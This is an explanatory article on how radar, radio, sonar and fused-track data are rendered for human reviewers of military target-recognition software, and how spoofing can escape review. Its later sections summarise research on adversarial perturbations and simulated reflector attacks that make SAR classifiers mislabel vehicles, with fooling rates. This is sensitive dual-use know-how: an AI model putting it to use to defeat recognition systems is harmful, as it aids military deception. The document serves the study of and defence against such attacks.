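# Human review of spoofed radar, radio and sonar data that people cannot read directly

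## How radar, radio and sonar data become something a person can look at

Armed forces use software to find and identify vehicles in radar images, transmitters in radio recordings, mines and submarines in sonar, and ships and aircraft in tracks merged from several sensors. Engineers call this software automatic target recognition (ATR). A human reviewer often has to confirm or reject the result before anyone acts on it. The sensor's source data is usually a long run of numbers that nobody can read directly, so the reviewer works from a rendering, which is a picture, plot or symbol that software makes from those numbers. An adversary may have spoofed the data, shaping it so that the system reports something false. Whether the reviewer can catch this depends a good deal on how the software made the rendering.

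A reviewer can spot a five-wheeled car in a doctored photograph from everyday experience, but few people know what a tank looks like in a radar image. Matzen, Haass and colleagues, in *Effects of Professional Visual Search Experience on Domain-General and Domain-Specific Visual Cognition*, note that most people have never seen an image from the kind of radar that maps the ground, and that analysts need extensive training to read one, although it superficially resembles a photograph. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, suggest that telling military vehicles apart in such images may take months of training and years of practice. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, point out that an attack on radar images doesn't need to be as visually subtle, because people find the images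 hard to interpret.

### Synthetic aperture radar

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into a detailed image of the ground. The delay of an echo gives the distance to the reflector. An echo that returns after 100 microseconds has travelled 30 kilometres, so the reflector is 15 kilometres away. The echo's phase (how far the wave has got through its cycle) gives position along the flight path. As the radar passes an object, the distance between them changes slightly from pulse to pulse, and the phase shifts in a pattern that depends on where the object lies along the path. Processing software adds up the echoes with their phases intact to sort the energy into a grid. Doerry and Bickel (2024), in *Notes on Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Quality*, list the method's assumptions: a flat, motionless scene and an accurately known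 flight path.

Each cell of the grid holds a complex number, which has a magnitude (the strength of the echo, also called amplitude) and a phase. Pixels with the values 3 + 4j and −3 + 4j (j is the square root of −1) both have magnitude 5, but their phases are 53 and 127 degrees. A grey-scale picture shows only magnitude, so the two pixels appear in the same shade. Suppliers distribute both versions. In NASA's table of SAR products, the complex image contains amplitude and phase, while the product meant for viewing contains only amplitude. The *Data Formats Summary* from Capella Space, a commercial satellite operator, distinguishes its complex products from its derived ones in the same way.

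The strongest echo in a scene can carry ten billion times the power of the weakest, but an ordinary display has only 256 shades of grey. Software therefore compresses the range with a square root or a logarithm and clips the extremes, and these choices change how the same ground looks. ATR software then cuts out a SAR chip, a small image centred on one candidate object. Much of the research uses chips from MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military vehicles that American laboratories recorded in 1995 and 1996. Ramirez and colleagues had only magnitude and phase files for two of the vehicle types, so they used a program to convert them to JPEG, which also discards some fine detail.

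The reviewer then sees an image with several properties that photographs lack. A field of grass looks grainy, an effect called speckle, because each pixel covers many small reflectors whose echoes reinforce one another in some pixels and cancel in others. Doerry and Bickel insist that speckle is a true response from the ground, so more transmitter power would not change the pattern. Averaging several images smooths it but usually loses the phase.

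Tall objects cause two further effects, shadow and layover. The shadow is a dark area behind the object where it blocks the beam. On flat ground, its length is the object's height divided by the tangent of the grazing angle, the angle between the beam and the ground. A vehicle three metres high casts a shadow of 17 metres at 10 degrees and three metres at 45. Layover happens because the top of a tall object, such as a mast, is closer to the radar than its foot, so its echo arrives earlier and the software plots it nearer to the radar. The top of a ten-metre mast appears about ten metres in front of its base at 45 degrees, but less than two metres in front at 10 degrees. In NASA's guide to reading SAR images, mountains with layover look as if they had fallen over towards the sensor. Motion also misplaces objects, because the processing treats the phase shift from a vehicle's movement as a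 different position along the flight path. A moving car can appear well off the road it is driving on.

The vehicle itself tends to appear as a scatter of bright points with no clear outline. Each point comes from a scatterer, an object or part of one that reflects energy back to the radar, often a corner where metal plates meet. When the vehicle turns, some corners stop facing the radar and others start to. Yue and Xu (2026), in *Intrinsic Scatterer Representation for Forward Scattering Modeling of Complex Radar Targets*, describe SAR images as sparse, point-like and highly sensitive to how the radar views the target. Changes in viewing angle can make classifiers, software trained to assign labels, much less accurate. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks on 40 types of civilian vehicle and tested them at viewing angles (how steeply the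 radar looks down) missing from the training set. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45, compared with 2.5% for guessing. These results are for software, but they suggest that a reviewer comparing a chip with a reference picture needs one taken from nearly the same direction.

### Radio signals

A radio receiver shifts the incoming signal down to a convenient frequency and stores it as I/Q samples, which are pairs of numbers that record amplitude and phase over time. Receivers commonly record a million pairs a second, and a person can't make sense of them as printed numbers.

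The usual rendering is a spectrogram, a picture of how the signal's energy is spread over frequency as time passes. *Waterfall* is another name for it when new lines keep scrolling in. Software chops the samples into short slices, computes how much of each frequency a slice contains and plots the strength as a colour. In symbols, for samples x[n], a window function w[n] that fades out the ends of each slice, slice length K and step H between slices,

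S[k, t] = Σₙ x[n + tH] · w[n] · exp(−2πjkn/K), with n running from 0 to K − 1,

and the colour at frequency k and time t stands for 20·log₁₀|S[k, t]|, the magnitude in decibels. The bars around S mark the step at which the phase goes. K is a compromise. At a million samples a second, slices of 1,000 samples separate frequencies about 1 kilohertz apart but blur anything shorter than a millisecond; slices of 100 samples follow events ten times as brief and blur frequencies ten times as far apart. Somebody chose that number, and the reviewer may not know what it was.

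Studies also differ in how they label the pictures. *Seeing Radio* (2026), a study of models that classify radio signals from pictures, uses spectrograms with no time or frequency axis so that the model relies only on the pattern. *RF-Analyzer* (2026) gives its models a waterfall with a calibrated frequency axis, a colour scale for power, and a title that states the centre frequency and sample rate. A reviewer could at least use these labels to check whether a signal is in the band where the claimed transmitter should operate.

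A constellation plot draws a dot for each symbol of the transmission, with the I value as the horizontal coordinate and the Q value as the vertical one. *MCANet* (2025) uses such plots because their geometry reflects the modulation, the scheme by which a transmitter encodes data in its wave. A scheme with four phases gives four clusters of dots, which noise blurs. The plot keeps phase, which the spectrogram drops, but it does not show when anything happened. The clusters are clear only if the software has already locked on to the signal's frequency and timing.

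A spectrogram leaves out part of the signal. *RF-GPT* (2026) calls it a "rich but lossy" representation, and *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of data in mobile networks, treats the loss as good for privacy, since nobody can decode a message from the picture. Whether the loss matters to a reviewer depends on the label being checked. A spectrogram can show that there is a wideband signal at a given frequency. *The RFML Ecosystem* (Wong, Clark and colleagues, 2020) describes a more ambitious task, recognising an individual transmitter by tiny manufacturing flaws that differ even between units of the same model. It calls these differences nearly imperceptible, and the networks that learn them often take in the raw samples, so a reviewer looking at a spectrogram has little evidence for checking such a label.

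### Sonar

Sonar uses sound instead of radio waves. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres a second in sea water, so an echo that returns after a tenth of a second comes from 75 metres away. A side-scan sonar, towed behind a ship or mounted on an underwater vehicle, sends a fan-shaped pulse out to each side and records the echoes. Software draws the echo strengths from each pulse as a line, from near to far, and stacks the lines as the sonar moves forward. The result looks like a picture of the sea floor lit from one side, with a bright edge where an object faces the sonar and a dark shadow behind it. Operators rely heavily on the shadow to judge the object's shape. If the sonar's speed is recorded incorrectly, the lines are too close together or too far apart, and a round object looks oval.

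Passive sonar only listens, using an array of underwater microphones that picks up sound from all around. Software combines the channels to favour sound from one direction. The operator may then see a frequency-time plot, made much like a radio spectrogram, on which the sound of steady machinery appears as long thin lines. A five-bladed propeller turning twice a second produces ten beats a second, and operators use such numbers to narrow down the type of ship.

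Headphone audio is the only rendering in the four chains that a person hears. The software still filters the sound, picks a direction and lowers any frequencies above human hearing, but much of the original survives, and the listener has some everyday experience of engines and knocking metal. This is perhaps the closest of all the renderings to a photograph. Listening still doesn't protect against a recording of a real ship played back under water.

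### Fused tracks

A fused track is an estimate of one object's position, course and identity, computed from several sensors' reports. Of the forms a reviewer sees, it is the furthest from the source data. Each sensor first processes its own data and sends a short report giving a detection's location, time and margin of error. Fusion software then matches reports to objects, a step called association, and combines each object's reports into one estimate.

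A one-dimensional example shows both steps. The software predicts that a ship will be at 10.0 km, with a standard error of 0.3 km. A new report puts a ship at 10.6 km, with a standard error of 0.4 km. The gap is 0.6 km and the combined standard error is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 km, so the report lies 1.2 standard errors from the prediction. Most systems would accept it as the same ship. The software then moves its estimate towards the report, and moves it further when the prediction is less certain. Here it moves 0.3²/0.5² = 0.36 of the gap, to about 10.2 km, and the standard error falls from 0.3 to 0.24 km. If the report was false, it has shifted the ship's estimated position by about 200 metres and lowered the calculated uncertainty.

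Identity can come from a different sensor than position. A radar may locate an object while a radio receiver indicates that it carries a certain hostile radar set, and the association step joins the two. The screen shows the result as one symbol, such as the red diamond that NATO forces use for a hostile object, with a few words beside it. Some systems let the operator open the track and see which sensors contributed, but otherwise the reviewer can judge only the symbol and those few words.

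### Where a falsehood can enter

An adversary can change the physical scene. For example, someone can place metal corner reflectors in a field as a decoy, so that they return bright points like those of a vehicle. The radar works correctly and records what is there. Lemeire and colleagues study a more refined version, in which a computer works out where to put reflectors on and around a real tank so that a classifier mislabels it. This is a form of adversarial perturbation, a change to an input computed to make a trained classifier err. Lemeire and colleagues also say that all tests of such physical attacks on SAR recognition so far have been simulations.

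An adversary can also make false objects appear by transmitting signals that a radar processes as real echoes, which is called deception jamming. If a copy of the radar's pulse arrives ten microseconds later than a true echo would, the radar computes an object 1.5 kilometres farther away, where there may be only sea. Doerry and Bickel distinguish such spoofing from ordinary jamming, which blinds the radar and is obvious to its operator.

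The software and the display come last, after reception. An intruder with access to a file server might alter the pixels of a stored image chip or swap the label beneath it. Many published attacks on SAR classifiers work this way and assume access to the data pipeline, which an adversary who places a reflector in a field does not need. If the intruder alters only the copy that goes to the classifier, the reviewer still sees a clean picture and may notice that the label does not fit it. A change made earlier in the pipeline affects both the classifier's copy and the reviewer's picture.

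Reviewers can settle only some of these cases by going back to the source data. A reviewer who suspects tampering with a stored image could have the image regenerated from the original recording, provided that nobody has altered the recording. This does not help against a decoy or a false echo, because the deception was already in the signal when the sensor recorded it.

### The reviewer's two questions

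When software labels an object in a radar image "tank", a reviewer confirming the result has to judge both whether the label fits the image and whether a tank was there when the radar passed. For the first judgement, the reviewer looks for the size and arrangement of bright points that a tank would produce. A reviewer who has only the image chip can make only this check, which a good decoy will pass.

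Even when nobody has tampered with the data, a correctly labeled image can show things that weren't there. Doerry and Bickel reproduce a SAR image of a tank that appears to have three gun barrels. The tank had only one, and the other two came from radar energy that bounced off the ground once or twice and so arrived late. The label "tank" is correct, but explaining the extra barrels took an analysis of the imaging geometry. A reviewer who has learned to ignore oddities like this will also ignore some of the traces that a spoofer might leave.

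The first question is complicated because the label may rest on something other than the object. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each MSTAR chip, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of bare ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these frames still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten types, because the ground around each type differed enough to identify it. In a newer collection, with test scenes that the network had not been trained on, the background lowered accuracy from 30.8% on the vehicle alone to 22.8% on whole chips. A reviewer who finds that "tank" fits the picture has checked the label against the vehicle, but the classifier may have relied on the ground around it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears to be.

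### Hit rate, false alarm rate and d′

Experimenters measure how well people do this by showing them a mixture of real targets and other objects and calculating two rates. The hit rate is the share of real targets that a person marks as targets. The false alarm rate is the share of other objects that the person wrongly marks as targets. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who marks everything as a target has a perfect hit rate.

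The sensitivity index d′ (read "d-prime") combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formula assumes that every image gives the viewer some strength of evidence, which follows one bell curve for targets and another, equally wide, for everything else. The viewer answers "target" when the evidence exceeds some threshold. d′ is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, and moving the threshold does not change it.

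Suppose 100 chips show real tanks and 100 do not. One reviewer marks 84 of the tanks and 16 of the others as tanks, which gives a d′ of 1.99. A second reviewer marks 98 of the tanks and 50 of the others, for a d′ of 2.05. The second reviewer has fewer correct answers, 148 against 168, but can tell tanks from non-tanks about equally well and is more willing to call something a tank. A reviewer who marks 95 in each group has a d′ of zero, despite the high hit rate.

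These figures can hide a reviewer's failure to detect spoofing. A decoy accepted as a target counts as a false alarm, and a real target disguised well enough to be passed over counts as a miss. If five of the 100 non-tanks are decoys whose pictures exactly match those of real tanks, the first reviewer, working as carefully as before, will mark 84% of them as tanks, the same rate as for real tanks. The false alarm rate over all 100 non-tanks rises from 16% to 19.4%, and d′ falls from 1.99 to 1.86, which looks like ordinary day-to-day variation. But the reviewer cannot tell the decoys from real tanks at all, so d′ for that distinction is zero.

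## What theory says a picture can and cannot reveal

If two scenes produce the same picture, a reviewer who has only the picture cannot tell them apart. Information theory turns this into a general limit. Let W be the state of the world (for example, whether a real tank or a decoy stood in the field), S the source data and R the rendering. The software makes R from S alone, so the three form a chain, W → S → R, and the data-processing inequality holds:

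I(W;R) ≤ I(W;S)

Here I(W;R) is the mutual information between the world and the picture, which measures in bits how much, on average, seeing the picture reduces uncertainty about the world. The inequality means that processing cannot add information about the world that was missing from the source data. The two sides are equal when the software discards no information about the world.

Suppose that tanks and decoys are equally common. Before anyone looks, the uncertainty is one bit. If the source data would settle the question, I(W;S) is one bit, but if the software draws the same picture in both cases, I(W;R) is zero and the reviewer can only guess. Most cases fall somewhere between. A reviewer who answers "tank" for 84% of the tanks and 16% of the decoys has extracted

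1 + 0.84·log₂ 0.84 + 0.16·log₂ 0.16 ≈ 0.37 bits.

The answer is derived from the picture, so the picture must have held at least 0.37 bits. If the decoy is so good that even the source data are the same as for the real thing, I(W;S) is zero, and no way of displaying the data will help.

The limit applies to a reviewer whose only evidence is the picture. Other evidence K, such as a patrol's report or a heat camera's image, reaches the reviewer without passing through the radar's source data S. The picture R and K together can hold more information about the world W than S does, so I(W;R,K) can exceed I(W;S). For example, a heat camera image that shows no warm engine may expose a decoy that the radar data could not.

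### Two examples of lost evidence

Magnitude images drop the phase, so complex pixels with values 3 + 4j and 5, which both have magnitude 5, appear in the same shade of grey. Zooming in, raising the contrast or adding colour will not separate them, because these operations use only the magnitude.

An intruder could change the phases in a stored image without changing the magnitudes. A classifier that takes complex values might then label the image differently, but every pixel of the reviewer's picture, which shows only magnitudes, would stay the same. Forensic checks that use phase, which a later section covers, need the complex data.

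The second example concerns fused tracks. Two equally reliable sensors report a ship's range as 10 and 12 km, and the software averages them to 11 km. Reports of 8 and 14 km also average to 11 km. If each sensor has a standard error of 2 km, the average has a standard error of 2/√2, or about 1.4 km, in both cases, because the usual formula depends on the sensors' stated errors and not on how far apart the reports are. The screen therefore shows the ship in the same place with the same uncertainty for either pair of reports.

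The gap between two unspoofed reports should have a standard error of about 2.8 km, so a gap of 2 km is unremarkable. A gap of 6 km is 2.1 standard errors. Unspoofed sensors would produce a gap that large about once in thirty pairs, and software that rejects only gaps above three standard errors would merge the reports. If the gap stayed near 6 km in report after report, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and one sensor might be receiving false echoes. The reviewer would still see a steady track at 11 km. A designer could fix this fairly easily by printing the gap beside the symbol.

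### Errors that the person and the machine share

The value of a second look depends on whether the reviewer and the machine go wrong on the same cases. Suppose that the machine mislabels 100 cases out of 1,000. If the reviewer independently misses 10% of those errors, ten get through, or 1% of all cases. If the reviewer misses half of them, 50 get through, or 5%. In general,

P(error gets through) = P(machine errs) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the machine erred).

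The second factor is easy to confuse with the reviewer's overall error rate. A reviewer who errs on 10% of all cases may err on a much larger share of the machine's mistakes, because a bad viewing angle or a cluttered background makes a case hard for both. Their separate error rates don't determine how many mistakes they share. If each gets 100 of the 1,000 cases wrong, they could share anywhere from none to all 100 of those mistakes, so between 0% and 10% of cases could get through.

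An adversary has a reason to choose inputs that fool both the machine and the human reviewer, which increases the overlap between their errors. Most research on whether inputs built to fool a machine also sway people has used photographs. A later section covers how often people reading radar images accept a machine's errors.

### What "imperceptible" means

In the best-known attacks on image classifiers, the altered photograph looks the same as the original. One explanation is that people review photographs, so an attacker has to hide the change. Lemeire and colleagues reason similarly when they argue that attacks on radar images can be less subtle visually. If this were the whole explanation, perturbations would be small only to keep people from noticing them, and we could learn little from them about how machines and people differ.

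Invisibility is not part of the definition, though. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, call this a common misunderstanding: an adversarial example is an input that someone designed to make a model err, whether or not a person can see the change. Researchers usually add a limit on size. With brightness running from 0 to 255, a limit of ε = 8 means that no pixel value may move by more than 8:

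max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε, where x is the original image and x′ the altered one.

The limit ε restricts how much the pixels can change, and only indirectly what people notice. In a human study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants were told to look for alterations in a set of 25 altered and 25 clean photographs. They flagged 42% of the altered images at ε = 16 and 27.4% at ε = 8, while random guessing would have flagged about half. Detection also depended on the attack method. In a second test, participants had to pick the 20 most altered-looking images out of 40, all made at ε = 16. They picked 84% of the images from one attack but only about 30% of those from two others.

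Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, define imperceptibility by what people report. They ask viewers to rate how modified an image looks, and they count an attack as imperceptible if the average rating for altered images is within a tolerance Δ of the average for originals:

|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ

Here R is a viewer's rating, E is the average, and they set Δ at 0.2. They tested six attacks that have no pixel limit on 346 participants, three that shift colours and three that use image generators, and all six failed. Their definition compares altered images with others from the same source and doesn't require them to look natural, so it suits radar well. An extra bright point in a SAR chip may be visible, yet viewers might rate the chip no more "modified" than untouched chips from the same source, since those are full of bright points too.

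"Imperceptible" had no settled meaning for radio signals when Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019) proposed one in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*. They called a change imperceptible if a receiver can filter it out and still decode the message about as accurately as before, whether or not a person could see the change. They also plotted one altered signal in two ways. The I and Q values looked almost unchanged, but a plot of the amplitude showed a more pronounced difference. A reviewer's chance of noticing the change would therefore depend partly on which plot the software drew.

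Human review is therefore only part of the explanation. Researchers do choose size limits with a viewer in mind, but changes that small work because of how the networks respond to them, and they would work even if nobody looked. Some are too small for anyone to see. Elsayed and colleagues point to a famous picture of a panda that a network labels a gibbon, in which the perturbation is smaller than one brightness step, so an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store it. Zhou and Firestone (2018) argue in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that such cases reflect the limits of eyes and monitors and reveal little about how people recognise objects.

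### Whether altered photographs also sway people

Elsayed and colleagues added a layer to each of ten networks to blur images roughly as the eye does, then built perturbations to fool all ten at once. The perturbations were large enough to see (ε = 32). Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on clean pictures or pictures with the perturbation turned upside down, so added noise alone did not explain the mistakes. In another condition, both labels were wrong. For example, people had to choose between cat and dog for an aeroplane altered towards "dog", and they picked the attacker's label more than half the time. Without the time limit, the perturbations generally did not change what people called the object.

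Reviewers usually have longer than a fifteenth of a second to look at a picture. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, left the pictures up until the viewer answered, and used much smaller changes, from ε = 2 to ε = 16. They showed two altered versions of one photograph and asked, for example, which version of an omelette looked more like a cat. At ε = 2, people chose the version that the attack had pushed towards the named class 52% of the time, while a network that had played no part in making the images did so 85.3% of the time. The human effect is statistically reliable but only two percentage points above chance. When participants named the object in a single picture, a task much closer to checking a label, they made few errors even at ε = 16.

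How much a perturbation affects human viewers depends on the kind of network the attacker uses to compute it. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared ordinary networks with "robustified" ones, which were trained on adversarial examples so that small changes would no longer cause them to misclassify a picture. Viewers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. Perturbations from an ordinary network barely affected their choices, but with perturbations of the same overall size from a robustified network, they chose an animal other than the original about 90% of the time. When the researchers designed perturbations to make viewers choose a particular wrong animal, viewers chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. The effect was much the same for viewing times between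 100 and 800 milliseconds.

The changes were larger than in most security research, up to the equivalent of moving every colour value by about 20 steps out of 255. This raises the question, which Elsayed and colleagues also discuss, of whether the viewers made a mistake or correctly described a picture that now showed something else. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) leans towards the second answer for some attacks. It describes an informal demonstration with two pictures, in which an audience choosing from a short list of labels mostly called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the model did. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives this answer broader support. It finds that perturbations from ordinary attack methods contain features people can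 recognise, even without a special constraint to put them there.

The distinction makes little practical difference to a reviewer, because someone who confirms "turtle" for a photograph of a dog is wrong either way. If the machine erred on 10% of cases and reviewers accepted the wrong label 60% of the time, 6% of all cases would pass review with a wrong label, compared with 1% under independent checking in the earlier example. It would be rash to assume the 60% applies to a reviewer with several minutes and a reference book.

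Other experiments tested whether people can guess how a network labels an image. Zhou and Firestone showed people patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects, such as an orange-yellow blob labeled a bagel. Given a choice between the network's label and a random alternative, people chose the network's label 74% of the time. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants did better than chance.

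In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data and found much less agreement between people and the network. With 48 labels, the average participant agreed with the network on about 10% of images, against 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants in the two versions of that experiment agreed with it on most images. The 88% included anyone who matched the network on as few as two of the 48 images. Dujmović and colleagues then ran a new test with four labels per image. Agreement was 49.8% when the three wrong labels were random, but fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, when the wrong labels named things that shared obvious features with the image, such as its colour or shape.

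The reanalysis is convincing, and it bears on how reviewers are asked to confirm a machine's label. A reviewer who must accept or reject the label "tank" beside a chip has no close alternatives to compare it with, and people in that position can find some resemblance to a label they would never have come up with themselves. Listing two or three similar vehicles beside the machine's label would be a harder test of whether the picture supports it.

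The most recent experiment suggests that the overlap is still partial. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which two robustified networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other people matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The design guarantees an average near 50%, because each choice agrees with exactly one of the two networks. It is more informative that none of the four was clearly ahead, and that 17 other networks, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between two people on the same pictures.

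People and networks share some errors on photographs, and the number depends on how the attacker made the image. The 1% figure is therefore not a safe assumption, but a person's judgement still adds something. All these viewers judged photographs or other ordinary images, where they could use everyday knowledge of animals and objects.

### What a good rendering and a trained reader can add

The data-processing inequality can make renderings sound like pure loss, and anyone who has tried to read a file of radar echoes would object. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the objection a mathematical form. Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. By that measure an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text, although nobody without the means to decrypt it can learn anything from it. They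 replace the ideal observer with one who has a limited set V of prediction rules. For a picture R, the remaining uncertainty about the world is

H_V(W|R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[R](W) over all rules f in V,

where f[R](W) is the probability that rule f gives to the true state of the world after the observer has seen the picture. The usable information is the drop in uncertainty that the picture brings:

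I_V(R → W) = H_V(W|∅) − H_V(W|R)

The symbol ∅ means that the observer has seen nothing. If V contains every possible rule, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. For a limited observer, processing the data can raise it, as decrypting a message or turning echoes into an image does. In the tank example, the source data might hold one bit about whether the vehicle is real. A person would get none of that bit from the raw echoes, but 0.37 bits from the picture.

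Xu and colleagues write that computation can "create usable information" and that this invalidates the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says, more carefully, that processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any, so the inequality stands. Both descriptions fit the mathematics because they concern different quantities. The gain in usable information is a good reason to give reviewers pictures, and perhaps several kinds of picture from the same data. But a picture cannot help a reviewer if it would look the same whether or not the data were spoofed. Xu and colleagues also prove that usable information is zero, for every set of rules, when the picture is statistically independent of what the reviewer is trying to determine.

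Training gives viewers more rules for reading a picture, which matters a great deal for radar. In *Preliminary Research on the Effectiveness of Gestalt Perceptual Principles in SAR Images*, You, Qian and Xu (2024) asked 58 university students without radar training to outline the object in SAR chips of aircraft, first without knowing what the chips showed and again after being told. About half of the outlines improved and the rest got worse, and the average overlap with an expert's outline did not change significantly. A similar hint about a blurry photograph would probably help most people.

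In a second task, the students had to pick the SAR chip that showed the same type of aircraft as a reference. For the B-52 bomber, they were right 47% of the time with one SAR chip as the reference, 67% with one ordinary photograph and 52% with two photographs, so more reference material did not consistently help. You and colleagues conclude that everyday visual knowledge transfers poorly to radar. They did not test trained readers, so the study does not show how far training can make up for this.

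A trained reader also knows things about radar that an attacker may have neglected. Lemeire and colleagues note that limits on pixel changes don't guarantee that an altered image obeys the physics of radar imaging. For example, suppose a group of bright points looks like a vehicle and has a shadow 2.8 metres long. If the beam met the ground at 45 degrees, the object was about 2.8 metres high, which is reasonable for a tank. If the angle was 10 degrees, it was only half a metre high, and the "tank" may be a few reflectors on the grass. The picture is the same in both cases, so a reader who knows the angle and the formula can learn more from it. In the notation above, I(W;R|K) can be larger than I(W;R). A full-height decoy with a metal skin would still pass, because its shadow is the right length.

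## Computer experiments with altered radar images

Most experiments on deceiving radar classifiers use the MSTAR chips. The standard set covers ten types of vehicle: two tanks, a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, four lighter armoured vehicles, a truck and a bulldozer. Researchers usually train a classifier on 2,747 chips recorded at a grazing angle of 17 degrees and test it on 2,425 recorded at 15 degrees. All the chips of one type show the same scene from different directions, as Lemeire and colleagues note, so the test chips closely resemble the training chips. According to *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* (2025), the accuracy of networks in labelling the chips rose from 84.66% in 2014 to 99.13% in 2016.

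Because these classifiers make so few mistakes on the original chips, researchers can attribute almost every mistake on altered chips to the alteration. But they can't assume that the same classifier would do as well, or fail in the same way, with other vehicles on other terrain.

### From altered files to added reflectors

The first studies, in about 2020, borrowed methods from research on photographs. A program computed a small change for every pixel of a chip and added it to the image file. In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) measured how much the success of this noise depends on the images available to the attacker. They changed each pixel by at most 16 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255 and tested the noise on eleven classifiers. The best attack computed from real radar images fooled the classifiers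 about 80% of the time on average, compared with about 40% for an attacker who had only synthetic images, which software generates from models of the vehicles. Peng and colleagues consider the second case more realistic, because the owners of a military classifier guard both the classifier and their radar recordings. They also present a method that narrows the gap.

Either kind of attacker still has to get the noise into the image. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* that the radar system makes the image internally, so the attacker would have to break into that system. Pixel noise is useful for finding a classifier's weak points, but few adversaries could use it in an attack.

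Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) also raise a physical objection in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*. Ordinary noise and filtering can disturb very small changes, and computed pixel noise looks nothing like the response of a real reflector. A strong reflector appears in a SAR image as a bright point with fainter streaks beside it. They therefore added simulated scatterers to MSTAR chips, allowing only changes that simple reflecting shapes could cause. Across eight networks, one scatterer produced a wrong label 53.7% of the time on average, two did so 77.1% of the time and three 87.2%. In one example, a network labeled a rocket launcher a tank with 97.43% confidence.

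Peng and colleagues raised a network's accuracy under attack by more than 40% on average by training it on chips with simulated scatterers. Training on pixel noise gave almost no protection against scatterers. A developer who has tested a classifier only against pixel noise could easily overestimate how well it would cope with objects in a field.

Some of these scatterers lay in the vehicle's shadow, where a real reflector would return almost nothing, so nobody could build that part of the attack. In their 2023 paper, Ye and colleagues kept every scatterer on the vehicle, where it would also move with the vehicle. They tested their attack on 100 chips that all nine of their classifiers had labeled correctly. It succeeded more often than the earlier attack did after they removed that attack's scatterers outside the vehicle.

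The best-known accuracy figures come from a follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2024), which used the same attack to test a detector of altered chips. A later section covers the detector. Without an attack, the AConvNet network labeled 97.3% of the chips correctly. Its accuracy fell to 47.7% with one added scatterer, 15.5% with two and 8.0% with three, which is slightly worse than guessing among the ten types. With three scatterers, the accuracy of the other two networks fell from 97.1% to 17.1% and from 98.4% to 12.8%.

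The program behind these figures had access to both the finished image and the classifier, and it computed a separate set of scatterers for each chip. A real attacker would have to place the reflectors before the radar passed, without knowing exactly what the image would look like. The experiment shows that small changes can make these classifiers fail, but the attack would probably succeed less often in the field.

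### When the viewing direction is unknown

Lemeire and colleagues dropped part of that assumption. A corner reflector sends back a strong echo over only about a quarter of a circle, and the vehicle's own bright points change as the radar moves around it. An arrangement of reflectors that misleads a classifier from the north may therefore fail from the east. The team looked for a single arrangement for each type of vehicle that would work from as many directions as possible. They simulated the reflectors' echoes, turned them into an image with the usual processing steps and added it to the MSTAR chip.

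Their measure is the fooling rate:

fooling rate = (chips labeled correctly without the reflectors but wrongly with them) ÷ (chips labeled correctly without them)

The fooling rate is the average of the rates for each type of vehicle. If a classifier gets 996 of 1,000 chips right and the fooling rate is 69.1%, the reflectors turn about 688 correct labels into wrong ones. On roughly the same scale, the 2024 results for AConvNet correspond to fooling rates of about 51%, 84% and 92% for one, two and three scatterers. Lemeire and colleagues decline to rank studies by fooling rate, because each study models its reflectors differently and an unrealistic model can produce a very high rate.

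The table gives their main results for AConvNet.

| Simulated reflectors | What the attacker knows about the viewing direction | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four, arranged at random | Nothing | 7.4% |
| Three, arranged by computer | Nothing | 40.7% |
| Four, arranged by computer | Nothing | 69.1% |
| Eight, arranged by computer | Nothing | 82.2% |
| One, arranged by computer | Direction to within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
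| One, arranged by computer | Exact direction | Up to 99.2% |

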